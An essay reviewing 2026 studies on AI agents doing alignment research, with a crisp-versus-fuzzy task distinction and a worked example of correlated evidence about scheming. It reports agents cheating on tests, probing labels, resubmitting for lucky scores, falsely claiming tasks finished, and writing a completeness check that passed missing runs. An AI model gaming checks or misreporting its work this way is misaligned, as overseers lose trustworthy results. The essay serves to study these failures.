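In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that automated alignment research could end in disaster even if no AI system tries to sabotage it. They distinguish crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. Experts can agree on whether the answer to a crisp task, such as proving a theorem, is right, but fuzzy tasks have no clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise, such as saying whether a picture contains a bus, which anyone can do. The dangerous fuzzy tasks are those where human judgement is also systematically wrong.

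They imagine a company that uses each generation of AI to help study the next. Before releasing a new system, the company needs an overall estimate of the chance that it is secretly pursuing goals of its own. Nobody can measure this directly, so the estimate has to rely on indirect measures such as honesty tests and probes of the system's internal activity. Somebody must judge how informative each measure is, and then how informative they are together.

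Both judgements can go wrong. An AI system that learns from people's approval will make fewer of the mistakes people notice, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be ones they miss. It may also make mistakes that no person would think of checking for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the subject of the test to the model being tested.

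The second judgement can be wrong even if every paper is correct. Suppose a company starts with a 50% chance that its new system is scheming, and ten papers each find evidence that is twice as likely if the system is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on one theory of how models behave, and there is still a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case the papers are no evidence either way. The chance of scheming is then about 5%, roughly fifty times higher. Agents with the same weights and training will probably share assumptions too, so many of their papers may provide little more evidence than a few.

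Human research has all these faults, as Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge. For much of the nineteenth century, physicists believed in an ether that carried light, and the mistake did little harm before later experiments corrected it. But in alignment, the first clear sign of an error could be the release of a dangerous system.

The argument shows that this could happen, but not how likely it is. Bowkis and colleagues cite some early signs. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished such a task in 29% of samples. They accept that people can still catch many errors like these fairly easily, but they worry about later systems working on problems where nobody knows the answer.

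Bowkis and colleagues list deciding which research directions deserve resources as one of the important tasks that people cannot supervise well. An AI adviser would have no large record of past agendas to learn from, so it would have to learn mostly from people's opinions, and it might become good at recommending whatever funders already find persuasive. A sudden increase in an agenda's output is also no longer a reliable sign of promise, because its problems may just be easy to automate.

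### What AI systems have done in alignment research

The best-known experiment used a crisp task. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 work on training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. They scored each method by how much it closed the performance gap between the weak model and the strong model trained on correct labels. For example, if the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong one would reach 80% with correct labels, a method that gets the strong model to 70% scores 0.5. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five more days, for about $18,000.

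That score slightly overstates how well the method works, because the agents could submit answers as often as they liked and so could gradually fit the test. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that on new kinds of task, the best method scored 0.94 for mathematics and 0.47 for coding. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the strong model worse at coding. When the researchers tried one of the agents' top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, they found no significant improvement.

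The agents also cheated in ways the researchers had not predicted. Some changed their answer to a single test question and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. On the coding task, where the strong model was supposed to learn from the weak one's judgements, an agent ran the code to see whether it worked. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries, which they could do because they knew what a proper solution would look like.

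*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) studied problems closer to those of real products. Claude Opus 4.8 agents looked for ways to train ten faults out of small models, including flattery, deception and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Each fault had three to five benchmarks, and a method scored zero unless it improved all of them. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

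For seven of the faults, Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. More surprisingly, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, most often an agent resubmitting the same model to try to get a higher score by chance.

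They then gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Opus 4.8, a more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet raised that version's score on an automated audit of the ten faults to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. The result is impressive, but the audit covers only faults that people already knew how to test for.

Agents do worse when the measurements need interpreting. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) asked ten agents to find the sparse autoencoder feature, out of more than 131,000, that best represented a concept such as Portuguese text. The agents often misread their own measurements. The best agent came close to the experts at choosing features that respond only to the concept, scoring 92.91 against their 98.92. But when Tan and colleagues used the chosen features to steer the model, the best agent scored 31.47 and the experts 57.75.

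Agents do even worse at open-ended research. In the case studies of *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents managed the engineering and proposed hypotheses that experts found interesting, but they struggled to think of a new approach when a hypothesis failed. *Into the Unknown* (2026) reports that agents often noted that they had missed a requirement but did not fix it. They also replaced the assigned work with something easier. In one case, Claude Fable 5 wrote a program to check that its experiments were complete, and the program passed them although four runs were missing. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) found so many cases of agents not checking their own work properly that it recommends examining an agent's files as well as its final report.

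These results fit the distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks fairly well, but they don't show fixed limits. In early 2025 the best agent scored 27% on a test of replicating machine learning papers, against 41% for people, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026). A year later, agents were beating researchers' ideas on some alignment problems. In both years, people could trust the scores only where they had a good way to check the work.

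The same review reports that agents explore a narrower range of questions than people do. In the study by Chen and colleagues, 98% of the methods for reducing flattery used the same basic approach, although agents that explored more widely did not score better. Wen and colleagues, by contrast, found that their agents did much better when each began from a different direction. A narrow search may be harmless when a benchmark rewards the right answer, but it is more dangerous when the benchmark is wrong, because then all the agents fail together.

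### What people should work on

One response is to favour agendas that AI can advance and people can check. Training known faults out of models is the clearest example, and ARC's work on estimators is another where its problems are exact. Funders can buy a lot of this research cheaply. Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour, excluding the computers it uses to train models, while they paid their human researchers $150 an hour.

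The drawback is that the funder would choose agendas by how easily people can grade the results. Many faults have no benchmark, either because they are new or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one. Chen and colleagues also warn that harder failures may appear only after an AI system has worked for days, making each experiment much longer. Progress on alignment could then slow while capabilities, which are easier to measure, keep improving quickly.

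The other response is to favour the research needed to trust automated researchers at all. Bowkis and colleagues take this to mean learning to predict how training on easy tasks carries over to hard ones, and developing scalable oversight for judgements people cannot make unaided. Neither is close to finished. For example, an AI system could learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, but that would be little use if the tests do not measure honesty. In a debate between two AI systems, the judge can check one step of a deductive argument, but no existing method of debate deals well with many pieces of evidence that may all be wrong for the same reason.

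This research also has an earlier deadline than most because it has to succeed before people hand over the fuzzy work. If AI systems take over most research in two years and dangerous ones arrive in five, a method finished in year four for checking AI systems that do research will be too late for much of its purpose. A new steering technique finished that same year could still be useful.

The two responses conflict less than they seem to, because computing power and people's time are different resources. Wen and colleagues want to hand well-specified problems to AI systems so that people can take on the vaguer and riskier ones. An extra person probably adds least to the agendas where agents do best, except by designing the tests and looking for cheating, so the agents' success is not a reason for more people to join those agendas. Human judgement is more useful for settling definitions, deciding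 whether a proxy still tracks its goal, and working out how to check automated researchers.

Wen and colleagues hope that some of the automated work will help with that last problem. If agents found a general method for weak supervisors to train strong models, people could use it to train AI systems on tasks that people cannot mark. The failure to improve Claude Sonnet 4 suggests that the agents had not found one by April 2026. Bowkis and colleagues propose measuring progress by giving an AI system the notes and code from a real research project that ended after the system's training data cutoff, letting it continue the work, and comparing its decisions with what the researchers did and found. A funder could run this test on finished alignment projects before letting AI systems choose the next ones.
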